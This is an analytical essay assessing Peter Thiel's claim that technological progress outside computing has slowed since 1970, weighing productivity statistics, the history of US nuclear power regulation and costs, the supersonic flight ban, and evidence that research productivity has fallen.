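# Peter Thiel's stagnation thesis and the warning that safety rules could stall AI

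## What does Thiel say has slowed down, and has it?

Peter Thiel is an investor who co-founded the payments company PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir. In 2004 he bought a tenth of Facebook for $500,000. He is also a libertarian essayist and speaker who has considerable influence on the American right, including on Vice President J.D. Vance. Since about 2008 he has argued that technological progress outside computing has been slow since about 1970, a claim usually called the stagnation thesis.

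Thiel distinguishes the world of bits, meaning computing and communications, from the world of atoms, meaning physical technologies such as energy, transport, medicine and construction. He grants that progress has been enormous in the world of bits, but he finds disappointment almost everywhere in the world of atoms. He thinks the visible success of computing and communications has hidden the poor record of physical technologies.

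### From peak oil to flying cars

*Peter Thiel disagrees with you* (2014), Parloff's profile for Fortune magazine, traces the first hint of Thiel's stagnation thesis to Clarium Capital, the hedge fund he ran after selling PayPal. Clarium's guiding theory was that the world was running out of oil and had no easy alternative. Parloff says Thiel was making the wider case in essays, talks and debates from about 2008. The Harvard Salient, a student magazine that interviewed Thiel in 2026, dates his first public statement of it to 2011. His best-known essay on the subject, "The End of the Future", appeared that year in the conservative magazine National Review, on 3 October according to *Is it the End of the Future?* in The Stanford Review, which Thiel founded as a student.

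In *The End of the Future* (2011), Thiel asked who could compare the pace of nanotechnology with that of cryptography or superstring theory if a single scientific field takes half a lifetime to master. He did not trust scientists to report honestly on their own fields, so he preferred results that an outsider could check. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Future and Its Enemies* quotes his conclusion that progress "has fallen short in many domains" compared with the hopes of the 1950s and 1960s.

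Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, compressed the complaint into a slogan. As *No Death no taxes*, a 2011 profile in The New Yorker, recounts, the firm's online manifesto opens: "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters." (The 140 characters were the maximum length of a Twitter post at the time.)

Thiel's argument combines two claims that need different evidence. One is that technology advances more slowly than it used to, and the other is that it has advanced more slowly than people in 1960 expected. The slogan and the line about lofty hopes support the second claim. Nobody was selling flying cars in 1970, so their absence today shows that a forecast was wrong, but it doesn't show a slowdown. Progress could have kept a steady pace for a century and still fallen short of what 1950s magazines predicted. The stagnation thesis depends on the first claim, which Thiel has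 to support with measurements.

### Thiel's indicators

In his 2026 interview with The Harvard Salient, Thiel began with the word "technology". In 1967, he said, it would have meant computers, rockets, supersonic aircraft, new medicines and the Green Revolution (the spread of high-yield crops to poorer countries), whereas in 2026 it mostly means information technology. Thiel infers that people use the word for whatever is still progressing, so its narrower meaning reflects narrower progress. The observation is sharp, but it is rather weak evidence, because people also stop calling a thing technology once they are used to it, whether or not engineers are still improving it. Few people would call a jet engine "tech" now, though jet engines are much better than they were in 1967.

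Thiel's most literal indicator is the speed of travel. Sailing ships got faster from the sixteenth century to the eighteenth, railways in the nineteenth, and cars and aircraft in the twentieth. Concorde, the Anglo-French airliner, flew at about twice the speed of sound, but its operators retired it in 2003 without a successor. Thiel said that people travel considerably more slowly than they did in the 1990s once you include the airport security queues that followed the attacks of September 2001.

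These facts are right, but it is less clear what they measure. How fast passengers fly depends on fuel prices, noise rules and what people will pay for a ticket, as well as on what engineers can build. Concorde was loud and burned a lot of fuel, and from 1973 the United States barred civil aircraft from flying at supersonic speed over land. Manufacturers worked on fuel efficiency instead. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated in 2015 that the average new airliner burned about 45% less fuel than its counterpart of 1968, an improvement that doesn't show up in a measure of speed. The security queue is not evidence about aircraft, but it is some evidence of how much inconvenience a society will accept to avoid a hazard, which is a subject Thiel cares about.

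Thiel also said that life expectancy is rising more slowly than it did earlier in the twentieth century, which is correct too. According to the US National Center for Health Statistics, US life expectancy at birth rose from 47 years in 1900 to about 71 in 1970 and 79 in 2024. But the timing does not fit his thesis. Most of the gain up to 1970 came before 1950, when clean water, vaccines and antibiotics cut child deaths from infection. Americans gained less than three years of life expectancy between 1950 and 1970, a period Thiel regards as good years, and about three in the 1970s alone. Life expectancy also depends on smoking, diet, drug overdoses and access to doctors, so it is at best a rough measure of medical technology.

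Thiel told the Salient that abundant technological progress ought to raise productivity and incomes, and that it has not done so. He added that younger generations believe they will do worse than their parents, and that he is inclined to believe them. Earnings are better evidence than expectations, which measure mood, but earnings depend on how income is distributed as well as on technology. Real output per person in the United States has more than doubled since 1973, while ordinary workers' wages have risen much less, so some of the disappointment must come from how Americans divided the gains. Thiel points out that inequality rose far more after 1970 than between 1945 and 1968. He attributes this to stagnation, since in an economy that hardly grows people get ahead mainly by taking from one another. That may be so, but if it is, flat wages partly reflect rising inequality and don't directly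 measure how fast technology is advancing.

Thiel also cites the falling output of the average scientist, which is a possible cause of the slowdown. Productivity is the closest thing on his list to a test of the thesis, and economists have measured it for decades.

### The productivity record

Labour productivity is economic output per hour worked. It rises when workers get better tools and methods, and also when they simply get more machines of the old kind. To separate the two, economists calculate total factor productivity, the part of output that measured labour and capital do not account for. In terms of growth rates:

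TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × growth of capital) − (labour's share × growth of labour)

Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 3% and hours worked by 1%, and capital earns a third of all income. Labour productivity then grows by about 2%. Total factor productivity grows by roughly 1.3%, which is output growth minus the contributions of capital (a third of 3%) and labour (two-thirds of 1%). Economists use this remainder as a rough gauge of technological progress, but it also includes everything else left out of the inputs, such as better management, changes in regulation and errors in the data.

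The table shows the American record. The labour productivity figures are the ones University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson used in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017). The total factor productivity figures are rounded from the series that economist John Fernald keeps for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco.

| Period | Labour productivity, growth per year | Total factor productivity, growth per year |
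|---|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.7% | about 2% |
| 1974–1994 | 1.5% | about 0.5% |
| 1995–2004 | 2.8% | between 1.5% and 2% |
| 2005–2015 | 1.3% | about 0.5% |

A difference of one percentage point in annual growth produces a large gap in output over decades. An economy that starts at 100 reaches 269 after 50 years if it grows at 2% a year, but only 164 if it grows at 1%, so the faster economy ends up about 64% larger. The drop in the table is roughly this size. If American labour productivity had kept growing at 2.7% a year from 1974 to 1994, an hour of work would have produced about 28% more in 1994 than it did.

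Thiel is right on his central point. Productivity growth did slow at about the time he says, and it fell more sharply in the measure meant to isolate technology. The rest of the table fits his account less neatly. From 1995 to 2004 productivity grew as fast as it had in the postwar boom, and most economists who have studied the revival attribute much of it to making computers and using them in businesses such as retailing. This fits the exception he makes for the world of bits. But growth fell again after 2004, as smartphones and social networks spread to almost everyone, so the world of bits did little to raise output per hour in those years.

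US labour productivity has grown faster in recent years. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, it rose about 2% a year between the end of 2019 and the autumn of 2025, compared with 1.5% over the previous business cycle. The Bureau's first estimate for the third quarter of 2025 was an annual rate of 4.9%, though productivity was only about 2% higher than a year earlier. Quarterly figures vary widely, and the Bureau revises them. Growth of 2% a year is clearly faster than in the 2010s but still slower than before 1973.

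To tell whether the slowdown is in atoms or in bits, one has to look at individual industries rather than national averages. Construction is the most striking case in Thiel's favour. Austan Goolsbee and Syverson, in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (2023), found that value added per construction worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. Value added per worker in the economy as a whole rose strongly over the same period.

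Rising education makes the case for a slowdown stronger than Thiel allows. The Salient's interviewer pointed out that far more Americans go to college now than in 1970, and asked why this had not raised growth. Thiel replied that human capital, like happiness, cannot be measured, and that people turn to such things when the measurable ones disappoint. Economists do measure it, by giving more weight to the hours of workers whose education earns them higher pay, and Fernald's series includes such an adjustment. The adjustment subtracts schooling's contribution from growth, which leaves less growth to attribute to technology.

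### Could the statistics be wrong?

A common objection is that the slowdown is partly an illusion, because official figures miss much of what digital technology provides. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts goods and services largely at the prices people pay. Search engines, online maps and video calls are free to the user, so they enter the figures mainly through advertising. If people value them at far more than the advertising is worth, true output has grown faster than measured output.

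In his paper, Syverson tests whether the gap could be large enough. He calculated that if US labour productivity had kept growing after 2004 as fast as it had in the decade before, the country would have produced about $3 trillion more in 2015, or some $9,300 per person. The largest published estimate he found of what free and cheap internet services are worth to their users, beyond what they pay, was less than a third of that. He also compared dozens of countries that slowed down at about the same time. If uncounted digital goods were to blame, the slowdowns should be biggest in the countries that use or make the most digital technology, but they are not.

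This seems to me close to decisive about the years after 2004, which are the years Syverson set out to explain.

The objection hardly applies to the slowdown of the 1970s, since the web was still twenty years away. Statisticians also missed a good deal before 1973. For example, the price of early penicillin did not reflect the value of the lives it saved. Bad measurement can explain a slowdown only if the errors grew a lot.

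Thiel, by contrast, told UnHerd that GDP exaggerates progress. When a homemaker takes a job and the family hires someone to look after the children, the economy has three paid jobs where it had one, and GDP rises even though the childcare was being done all along. He is right about GDP, and about household incomes, which rise when a second adult takes a job. The problem affects output per hour much less, because the new jobs add hours as well as output. This is a good reason to judge the thesis by productivity rather than total growth.

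### Atoms that did improve

Some physical technologies have improved greatly since 1970. Solar panels cost $106 per watt of capacity in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, after inflation, according to Our World in Data, a research site at Oxford. Micah Ziegler and Jessika Trancik, in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline* (2021), found that the price of lithium-ion cells fell by about 97% between 1991, when they first went on sale, and 2018. In December 2015, SpaceX landed the first stage of a rocket that had just put satellites into orbit, which made it possible to reuse the hardware. NASA engineer Harry Jones calculated in 2018 that SpaceX's Falcon 9 could carry a kilogram to low orbit for about $2,700, compared with $54,500 on the Space Shuttle.

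In 2014 Thiel gave Parloff a list of disappointing fields that included energy and space travel. Thiel can fairly answer that he helped fund one of the exceptions, since Founders Fund was an early backer of SpaceX. He can also say that these industries were too small to affect national figures for most of the period. Solar panels, for example, got steadily cheaper through the 1980s and 1990s but supplied almost none of the world's electricity. Still, the examples rule out any version of the thesis in which physical technology in general stagnated. "Atoms" may be too broad a category, because it covers both solar panels and battery cells, which manufacturers mass-produce and have made at lower cost as output grew, and houses, which builders put up one site at a time without similar savings.

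### What Thiel thinks now

Thiel argues that progress has slowed, not that it has stopped altogether. He stressed this in *A Mind-Bending Conversation with Peter Thiel* (2025), an episode of the New York Times podcast Interesting Times, where he told the host, columnist Ross Douthat, that he still broadly believed in the stagnation thesis. He considered AI a big development but was unsure that it was big enough to end the stagnation. His working guess was that it would matter about as much as the internet had, which he credited with adding perhaps a percentage point a year to growth for ten or fifteen years. That is close to the size of the revival of 1995 to 2004, after which growth fell again.

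A critic in The Nation (2025), a left-wing magazine, read the interview as an admission of failure. Thiel's political side had won, the critic wrote, yet by his own account the stagnation was as severe as ever, so perhaps it was in his own mind. The criticism about politics is partly fair, but "as severe as ever" overstates what Thiel told Douthat, and the productivity figures show that the slowdown was not just in his mind.

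By the autumn of 2026 Thiel seems to have moved a little further. In September he gave an interview to Mathias Döpfner, head of the German publisher Axel Springer, which gave Thiel its 2026 award in Berlin that month (Grimberg, 2026, *Deutschland, ein Springer-Märchen*). According to a machine-assisted summary on the website CEO Interviews, Thiel said he had changed his mind about the thesis "to some extent". According to the summary, he still believed that progress in the world of atoms had slowed since the 1970s, but thought the argument around AI had changed, with people now debating whether progress is too fast.

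## Did regulation and fear of accidents stop nuclear power?

Nuclear power is Thiel's main example of a technology that stalled because people became afraid of it. By the end of 1974, American utilities had ordered 238 reactors. They ordered 13 more over the next four years and then none for about three decades. Reactors supplied a fifth of US electricity in 1988 and supply roughly the same share now.

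### Thiel's two explanations

Thiel (2015), in *The New Atomic Age We Need*, a New York Times article, blamed the stall in nuclear power on cost overruns, technical challenges and an unlucky coincidence. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, less than two weeks after the release of *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a nuclear accident. Utilities then cancelled about a hundred reactors, he wrote, and the American grid could have been carbon-free years ago if building had continued. He called high cost the "most fundamental obstacle" and thought new designs might overcome it. But he said regulators had written their rules for traditional reactors, which left the new designs almost no path to approval.

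In 2026 he told The Harvard Salient that the accidents were only the "official story". He said that Canada and the United States had passed reactor technology to India, which tested a bomb in 1974, and so reactors turned out to be dual-use, with both civilian and military uses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, officially exists to make them safe, but Thiel said that "its real mandate is to stop nuclear proliferation", the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. He added that it had approved basically no reactor designs in almost fifty years. This account is quite different from the one he gave in 2015, because he now blamed security fears and treated public worry about accidents as little more than a cover.

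India did make its bomb with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, but the rest of the account does not fit the dates. Thiel places the Commission's founding in the late 1970s. According to the chronology in Holl, Anders and Buck (1986), *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*, it began work on 19 January 1975, and President Nixon had proposed splitting up its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, in June 1973, eleven months before the Indian test that supposedly inspired the plan for a separate regulator. The old agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and the NRC's *Our History* records that supporters and critics of the industry agreed on separating the two roles. The same history describes preventing a major accident as the focus of the Commission's programmes, and protecting nuclear material from theft as one task among several, though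 an agency would be unlikely to disclose a secret mandate on its website.

Fear of proliferation did affect another part of the industry. In 1977 President Carter deferred the reprocessing of spent fuel, which extracts plutonium, and delayed the breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it burns. President Reagan lifted the ban on reprocessing in 1981, and the Senate ended funding for the demonstration breeder in 1983. These decisions did not stop utilities from building ordinary water-cooled reactors, which run on uranium far too dilute for a bomb. Building more of these reactors in the United States would not have given the bomb to a country that lacked one.

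Thiel's claim about designs is wrong as he stated it. The NRC's *Backgrounder on New Nuclear Plant Designs* lists seven that the Commission has certified since 1997, though two of the certifications have expired. American utilities have built only one of the seven designs, Westinghouse's AP1000, and two of these reactors run at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Another design, NuScale's small modular reactor, lost its first group of customers in 2023 after the expected price of its electricity rose steeply. Buyers have therefore been harder to find than approved designs. Thiel's 2015 complaint holds up better, because all seven certified designs are water-cooled, and a company with a different kind of reactor has had a harder time.

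He also credits President Eisenhower with the promise of power "too cheap to meter", but the phrase comes from a 1954 speech to science writers by Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. According to the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter*, Strauss said that he was predicting as a private person, and the power industry was unhappy with him. One utility president called the idea a myth because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. Engineers and utilities at the time had promised much less than Strauss, whose speech makes nuclear power look like a broken promise.

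### Utilities stopped ordering before the accident

The yearly figures in this table come from the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), an official study of why utilities canceled reactors they had ordered.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Reactors cancelled | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | |
| 1973 | 41 | 0 | Arab oil embargo begins (October) |
| 1974 | 28 | 7 | India tests a bomb (May) |
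| 1975 | 4 | 13 | Nuclear Regulatory Commission begins work (January) |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | California restricts new nuclear plants |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | Carter defers reprocessing |
| 1978 | 2 | 14 | |
| 1979 | 0 | 8 | Three Mile Island accident (March) |
| 1980 | 0 | 16 | |
| 1981 | 0 | 6 | |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | |

The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 did not end the nuclear boom. Reactor orders had already fallen by nine-tenths between 1973 and 1975, and 52 of the 100 cancellations came before that year.

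Slower growth in demand for electricity is the most obvious possible cause. Until the early 1970s the industry's regional councils expected peak demand to grow by about 7% a year or more, which meant doubling the country's power stations within a decade. The oil embargo then pushed up electricity prices and slowed the economy. By 1978 the forecasts ranged from 3.3% to 6%, and by 1981 from 1.8% to 4.2%. Utilities that had ordered reactors to meet the earlier forecasts no longer needed many of them.

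Borrowing also became more expensive. A typical utility paid 4.7% on new bonds in 1965, 10.3% in 1975 and 13.4% in 1980. In the second half of 1974 alone, utilities postponed about half of all their nuclear projects because of worsening finances and lower forecasts of demand, according to a government report quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*.

The Energy Information Administration collected the reasons that utilities or their state regulators gave for each cancellation, often several. They cited lower demand for 52 reactors, financial constraints for 44 and regulatory change or uncertainty for 38, but never gave regulation as the only reason. Congress's auditors at the GAO had listed similar reasons in *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), with demand first and a "complex, and slow regulatory system" third.

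The early collapse in orders is strong evidence against fear of accidents like Three Mile Island as the cause, but only weak evidence against regulation. Utilities cancelled only 39 fossil-fuel units over the same eleven years, although slower demand and high interest rates affected coal plants too. Safety rules helped make reactors slower and more expensive to build, which made them the obvious plants to cut. Regulation had also tightened well before the accident. In 1971 a federal court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that the Atomic Energy Commission had to weigh a plant's wider environmental effects before licensing it. Safety standards multiplied in the same years, as utilities ordered larger reactors and operators found unforeseen problems.

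### How a safety rule raises the cost

Suppose the regulator decides, halfway through construction, that cables for the main and backup safety systems must run through separate rooms. Engineers redraw the plans, and workers tear out what they have already installed. Other crews wait while the company keeps paying them and their supervisors. The plant opens late, so the utility pays interest on its loans for longer before the plant produces any electricity to sell.

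The interest can matter more than the cables. If a company spends a sum C in equal yearly instalments over T years and borrows at an interest rate r, it owes on completion:

C × [(1 + r)^T − 1] / (r × T)

If a utility spreads $1 billion of construction work over six years at 10% interest, it owes about $1.29 billion when the plant opens. If new rules add 20% to the work and stretch the job to twelve years, the bill rises by two-thirds to $2.14 billion, and most of the increase is interest. The same rules would add about $460 million at 5% interest, compared with $850 million at 10%. A delay that a utility could have absorbed in 1965 might therefore have ruined the project in 1975, which makes it hard to divide the blame between regulators and lenders.

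Delays can make a nuclear plant open too late to meet expected demand, which leads utilities to choose coal plants that can open sooner. Utilities also can't predict a nuclear plant's final price when they don't know what the next rule will require. The Energy Information Administration concluded that regulation could indirectly lead to cancellation in these ways, although utilities never gave it as the sole reason.

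### What Three Mile Island changed

The accident melted about half of the reactor's core but released little radiation. The Commission issued no operating licences for ten months. It then required approved evacuation plans before a plant could open, and paid much more attention to operator training and to small equipment failures that could grow into large accidents.

These changes affected plants under construction most. Utilities abandoned 18 partly built reactors between 1980 and 1982, whereas before 1980 they had cancelled only reactors on which construction had not started. Pielke notes in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that American plants finished in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, while by the late 1970s the same types of reactor routinely took 150 to 200. By 1984 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment described nuclear power as an option "that no electric utility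 would seriously consider".

Thiel's own example from this period is the William H. Zimmer plant in Ohio, which its owners converted to coal in 1984 when it was nearly finished. Regulators contributed to that decision. The Commission had stopped safety-related work there in 1982, after inspectors found doubtful welds and unreliable quality records. Whether the Commission was too cautious depends on whether the welds were sound, which the owners could not prove.

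### Costs in other countries

If nuclear power is expensive by nature, it should have become expensive everywhere. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compares the overnight costs of 349 reactors in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea, more than half of all those built worldwide. The overnight cost is what a plant would cost if a company could build it overnight and pay no interest.

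American construction costs rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for the most expensive plants finished after Three Mile Island, in 2010 dollars. Much of the rise came early, with the cost per kilowatt roughly tripling among reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the accident. French costs rose far more gently, and South Korean costs fell by about half between the country's first reactors and those it began in the 2000s. The paper concludes that nuclear technology has no built-in tendency to become more expensive.

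Nordhaus drew a stronger lesson in *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, an essay for the Breakthrough Institute, the pro-nuclear think tank where he and Lovering worked. He wrote that after the Three Mile Island accident, costs soared for the plants then under construction, about a third of the American fleet, and that the United States stopped building nuclear plants as a result. He was right about the costs but wrong about the order of events, since utilities had almost stopped ordering plants by 1975, before the accident.

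Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected that overnight costs leave out interest, a large part of the cost of a slow project, and that the original paper ignored problems with the French figures. They also called it misleading to include early experimental and demonstration reactors. These were small and expensive, so a trend that starts with them is more likely to slope downwards.

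The objection about interest is correct, but including interest would widen the gap between countries, because American plants took much longer to build than French or Korean ones. The quality of the Korean data is a more serious worry. The figures came from the industry, and nobody outside it has audited most of them. In 2012 and 2013, South Korean investigators also discovered that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of reactor parts, which suggests that some of the savings may have come from skipping checks.

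Even with a generous allowance for bad data, France is strong evidence against the claim that regulation and fear of accidents were enough to stop nuclear power. It had regulators and an anti-nuclear movement too, and it kept building after Three Mile Island. It differed from the United States mainly in organisation. One state-owned utility, Électricité de France, ordered a few standard designs in long series from one reactor manufacturer. South Korea did much the same from the 1980s. In the United States, the GAO counted 64 utilities that owned the 110 plants licensed by the end of 1988. Many had ordered plants to their own specifications, so a new rule might need a different solution at each site, whereas French engineers could work out one solution for a whole series.

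France lost its ability to build reactors quickly and cheaply. When construction of its next reactor began in 2007, at Flamanville in Normandy, the country had not started building a new one for well over a decade. The reactor took 17 years to complete and cost about four times the original estimate.

### What drove up American costs

In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) used data from 107 American plants to estimate that each doubling of the country's total nuclear capacity had multiplied the cost of a new plant by about 2.15. Costs rose even within each of the four most common reactor designs, and in three of the four the first plant was the cheapest, although manufacturers usually expect repetition to make a product cheaper.

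They then split the cost of one standard Westinghouse plant into 61 items and tracked each from 1976 to 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, caused 72% of the cost increase. The government database that supplied the figures lists several overlapping reasons, including a growing number of safety rules, work redone because designs kept changing, and managers preoccupied with inspections.

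To estimate the share due to safety regulation, the researchers modelled the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that holds in radioactive material during an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed roughly 30% of the rise to safety staff and inspections interfering with work on site. Another 30% came from design changes, mainly a much thicker steel shell in the AP1000, which cools itself in an emergency without powered pumps. The remaining 40% or so came from workers getting less done for other reasons. In one survey, craft workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because they lacked materials or tools or because crews got in each other's way.

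The 30% for interference probably understates what safety cost. Designers thickened the shell partly for safety, and the researchers counted some of the slowdown from stricter quality standards as a design matter. But the containment building accounts for only 3 to 4% of a plant's cost, and sorting its history into categories took much judgement. A fair reading is that safety requirements caused a large part of the increase, perhaps half on a generous count, and that poor management would have made American reactors expensive anyway.

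Faster approval would not have prevented the delay and cost overrun at the Vogtle nuclear plant. Its two new reactors had a certified design and a licence to build and operate before the main construction began, but they opened about seven years late, in 2023 and 2024. They cost more than $30 billion in total, against an early estimate of $14 billion.

### Reforming the Commission

The Trump administration has nevertheless focused on speeding up approval. An executive order of 23 May 2025 gave the Commission at most 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor, and required it to rewrite its regulations, with final rules due in November 2026. The order also directed the Commission to reconsider its assumption that any dose of radiation, however small, adds to the risk of cancer. That assumption affects cost because it gives designers no level of exposure below which they can stop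 adding protection. The administration's stated aim is to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050.

The following month President Trump dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said he had been given no cause. During the government shutdown that autumn, the Commission suspended normal operations but kept working on tasks under the order, according to a notice on its page for the history *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). In December 2025 its staff finished the safety review for a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, months ahead of schedule. The developer, TerraPower, had applied in March 2024, so the review was well under way before the order. The Commission has also extended the life of a design certification from 15 years to 40, according to its *Design Certification Renewal Application Review*.

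These changes address the complaint Thiel made in 2015 and should help companies with unusual designs. Their effect on the price of a finished plant will take years to appear, because no commercial plant licensed under the new timetable could have been built by late 2026.

### The ban on supersonic flight over land

Regulation affected reactors mostly through cost, whereas the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land outright. The Federal Aviation Administration imposed the ban in 1973 because of the sonic booms heard along the aircraft's path. In 1964 the agency had subjected Oklahoma City to several booms a day for about six months, and roughly a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with them. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to repeal the ban and set noise limits instead.

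Concorde would probably have failed even without the ban. Pan Am and TWA, the two American airlines that mattered most to its makers, gave up their options to buy it in January 1973, a few months before the rule took effect. They may have expected the rule, which the agency had proposed in 1970, but they had other reasons. On an Atlantic crossing Concorde burned about as much fuel as a Boeing 747 that carried three or four times as many people, and it could not cross the Pacific without refuelling. Then the price of oil rose. The Soviet Union allowed its supersonic airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144, to fly over land, but the state airline withdrew it from passenger service after 55 flights.

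The ban probably did more harm to the aircraft that might have followed. It limited speed rather than noise, which was the actual nuisance, so manufacturers had no reason to work on a quieter boom. Even a company that had solved the problem in 1990 could not legally have sold supersonic flights from New York to Los Angeles. NASA first flew the X-59, an experimental aircraft designed to produce a quieter boom, in October 2025.

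## What else could explain the slowdown?

Thiel sorts the possible causes of the slowdown into "nature" and "nurture". On the nature side, scientists made the easy discoveries first and the remaining ones take more work. On the nurture side, society became averse to risk, and science became, as he put it to The Harvard Salient, "feminized, bureaucratic, and regulated". He leans towards nurture, partly because it is more hopeful, since a country can change its rules and habits.

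He also distrusts the nature explanation because it suits the people who offer it. He said that scientists who have failed want the fault to lie in the stars and not in themselves. Their motive is a reason to check the claim, but it isn't evidence against it. The same suspicion applies to Thiel, who has invested in nuclear and biotechnology companies and so has an interest in blaming regulators. He was less firm in an interview with the Hoover Institution, where he called the slowdown overdetermined, meaning that it has more causes than are needed to explain it. He also allowed that discovery may have become harder in some fields, such as particle physics.

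### Thiel's arithmetic

Thiel says universities now produce about 100 times as many PhDs as in the 1920s. Even if science still advanced as fast as it did then, which he doubts, the average scientist would be only a hundredth as productive.

The figure of 100 is right only for the start of the decade. American universities awarded 562 doctorates in 1920, according to National Science Foundation records. They awarded 58,131 in 2024, or 103 times as many, according to *U.S. doctorate awards*, a report from the foundation's statistics centre, NCSES. But the annual number more than tripled during the 1920s, and the average for the decade was about 1,190. Measured against that average, the increase is 49-fold and the fall in output per scientist is 98%. A 98% fall leaves today's average scientist with twice the output that a 99% fall would. Both counts include historians and education researchers,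 but this hardly affects the comparison, because science and engineering made up 64% of doctorates in both the 1920s and the late 1990s.

A more serious problem is that Thiel divides European discoveries by the number of American doctorates. His examples of progress in the 1920s are quantum mechanics and penicillin. Physicists in Germany, Denmark and Britain did most of the work on quantum mechanics, and Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in London. The United States was then a minor scientific power with unusual room to grow, so the growth in its doctorates exaggerates how much the world's scientific workforce has expanded.

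Output per scientist falls if discoveries become harder (nature) or if scientists spend their days on paperwork (nurture), so even a perfect count of output would not be evidence for nurture over nature. To tell the two apart, we need to look at a field that regulators have mostly left alone.

### Computing needed more researchers too

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, supplied one. They start from an identity:

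growth rate of a technology = research productivity × effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines research productivity as the rate of improvement divided by research effort. It measures effort as spending on research and development (R&D) divided by the going wage for highly educated workers. The resulting "effective number" of researchers therefore includes spending on laboratories and equipment.

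Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Chipmakers kept up that pace for decades, but by 2014 it took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Since the growth rate stayed the same while the effort multiplied by 18, research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its old level, a drop of about 94%. The researchers found declines almost everywhere else they looked:

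| Measure of progress | Period | Average yearly fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 6.8% |
| US corn yields | 1969–2009 | 6% to 10%, depending on which research counts |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | 3.5% |
| Productivity of the whole US economy | 1930s–2010s | 5.1% |

These figures fit poorly with Thiel's explanation. A company can sell a new chip without a regulator's approval, while a new drug must pass years of trials overseen by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Yet research productivity fell about twice as fast in chips as in drugs. The comparison is weak evidence, because drug productivity is measured by counting approvals, and one medicine can be worth more than a hundred others. But the fall in chips is hard to dismiss. Engineers had to shrink components from about a hundredth of a millimetre to some tens of atoms across,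 and each step was harder than the last. Progress in chips became much more expensive with hardly any regulation, so regulation cannot be the whole reason that progress became more expensive.

The size of the decline depends on how one measures progress. *Should-Read*, a short Equitable Growth comment on an early draft, questions the use of a constant percentage rate as the benchmark. Doubling the transistor count of Intel's first microprocessor meant adding 2,300 transistors, while doubling that of a chip with ten billion means adding ten billion. Measured in transistors added per researcher, research productivity has soared. But Thiel can't use this objection, because the productivity slowdown he relies on is also a fall in a percentage rate.

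In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, the economist Matt Clancy reviewed evidence beyond the chip figures and concluded that technological improvements take more and more R&D across a wide range of fields.

### Harder ideas do not have to mean slower growth

In the identity, growth stays constant if research effort rises as fast as research productivity falls. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation*, an essay for a forum on the study of progress, makes this point against people who treat the Bloom paper as proof that the slowdown was inevitable. In chips, for example, research productivity collapsed but progress continued. At the rate in the table, the United States has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growth steady.

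Thiel could still be partly right. Chipmakers hired more researchers because they could sell what those researchers developed. A company that expects to wait fifteen years for permission to build a reactor has much less reason to hire more researchers. Regulation might therefore slow progress mainly by discouraging the extra effort that harder discoveries require.

Research effort faltered at about the time the slowdown began. According to NSF's *US Doctorates in the 20th Century*, national spending on R&D grew by about 8% a year after inflation between 1953 and 1969. After the moon landing, with the Vietnam War straining the federal budget, the government cut research spending until 1975. New doctorates peaked in 1973 and fell to about 31,000 a year by the end of the decade. Thiel told the Salient that funding isn't quite the right place to look, because the inputs have gone up so much.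 He is right about the century as a whole, but not about the years when the slowdown began.

However, the cuts probably came too late to have started the slowdown. Research usually takes many years to reach factories and shops, so a cut in 1969 should have hurt productivity in the 1980s more than in 1973. Also, much of the money that was cut had gone to space and defence, which add little to measured productivity.

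### Inventions that happen only once

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, gives the fullest version of the nature explanation in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). He argues that late nineteenth-century inventions such as electric power, the internal combustion engine and indoor plumbing changed life in ways that nobody can repeat; a household, for example, can stop carrying water from a well only once. In 1870 almost no American home had electricity or running water, and by 1940 most urban homes had both. Later inventions, including computers, changed a narrower part of life.

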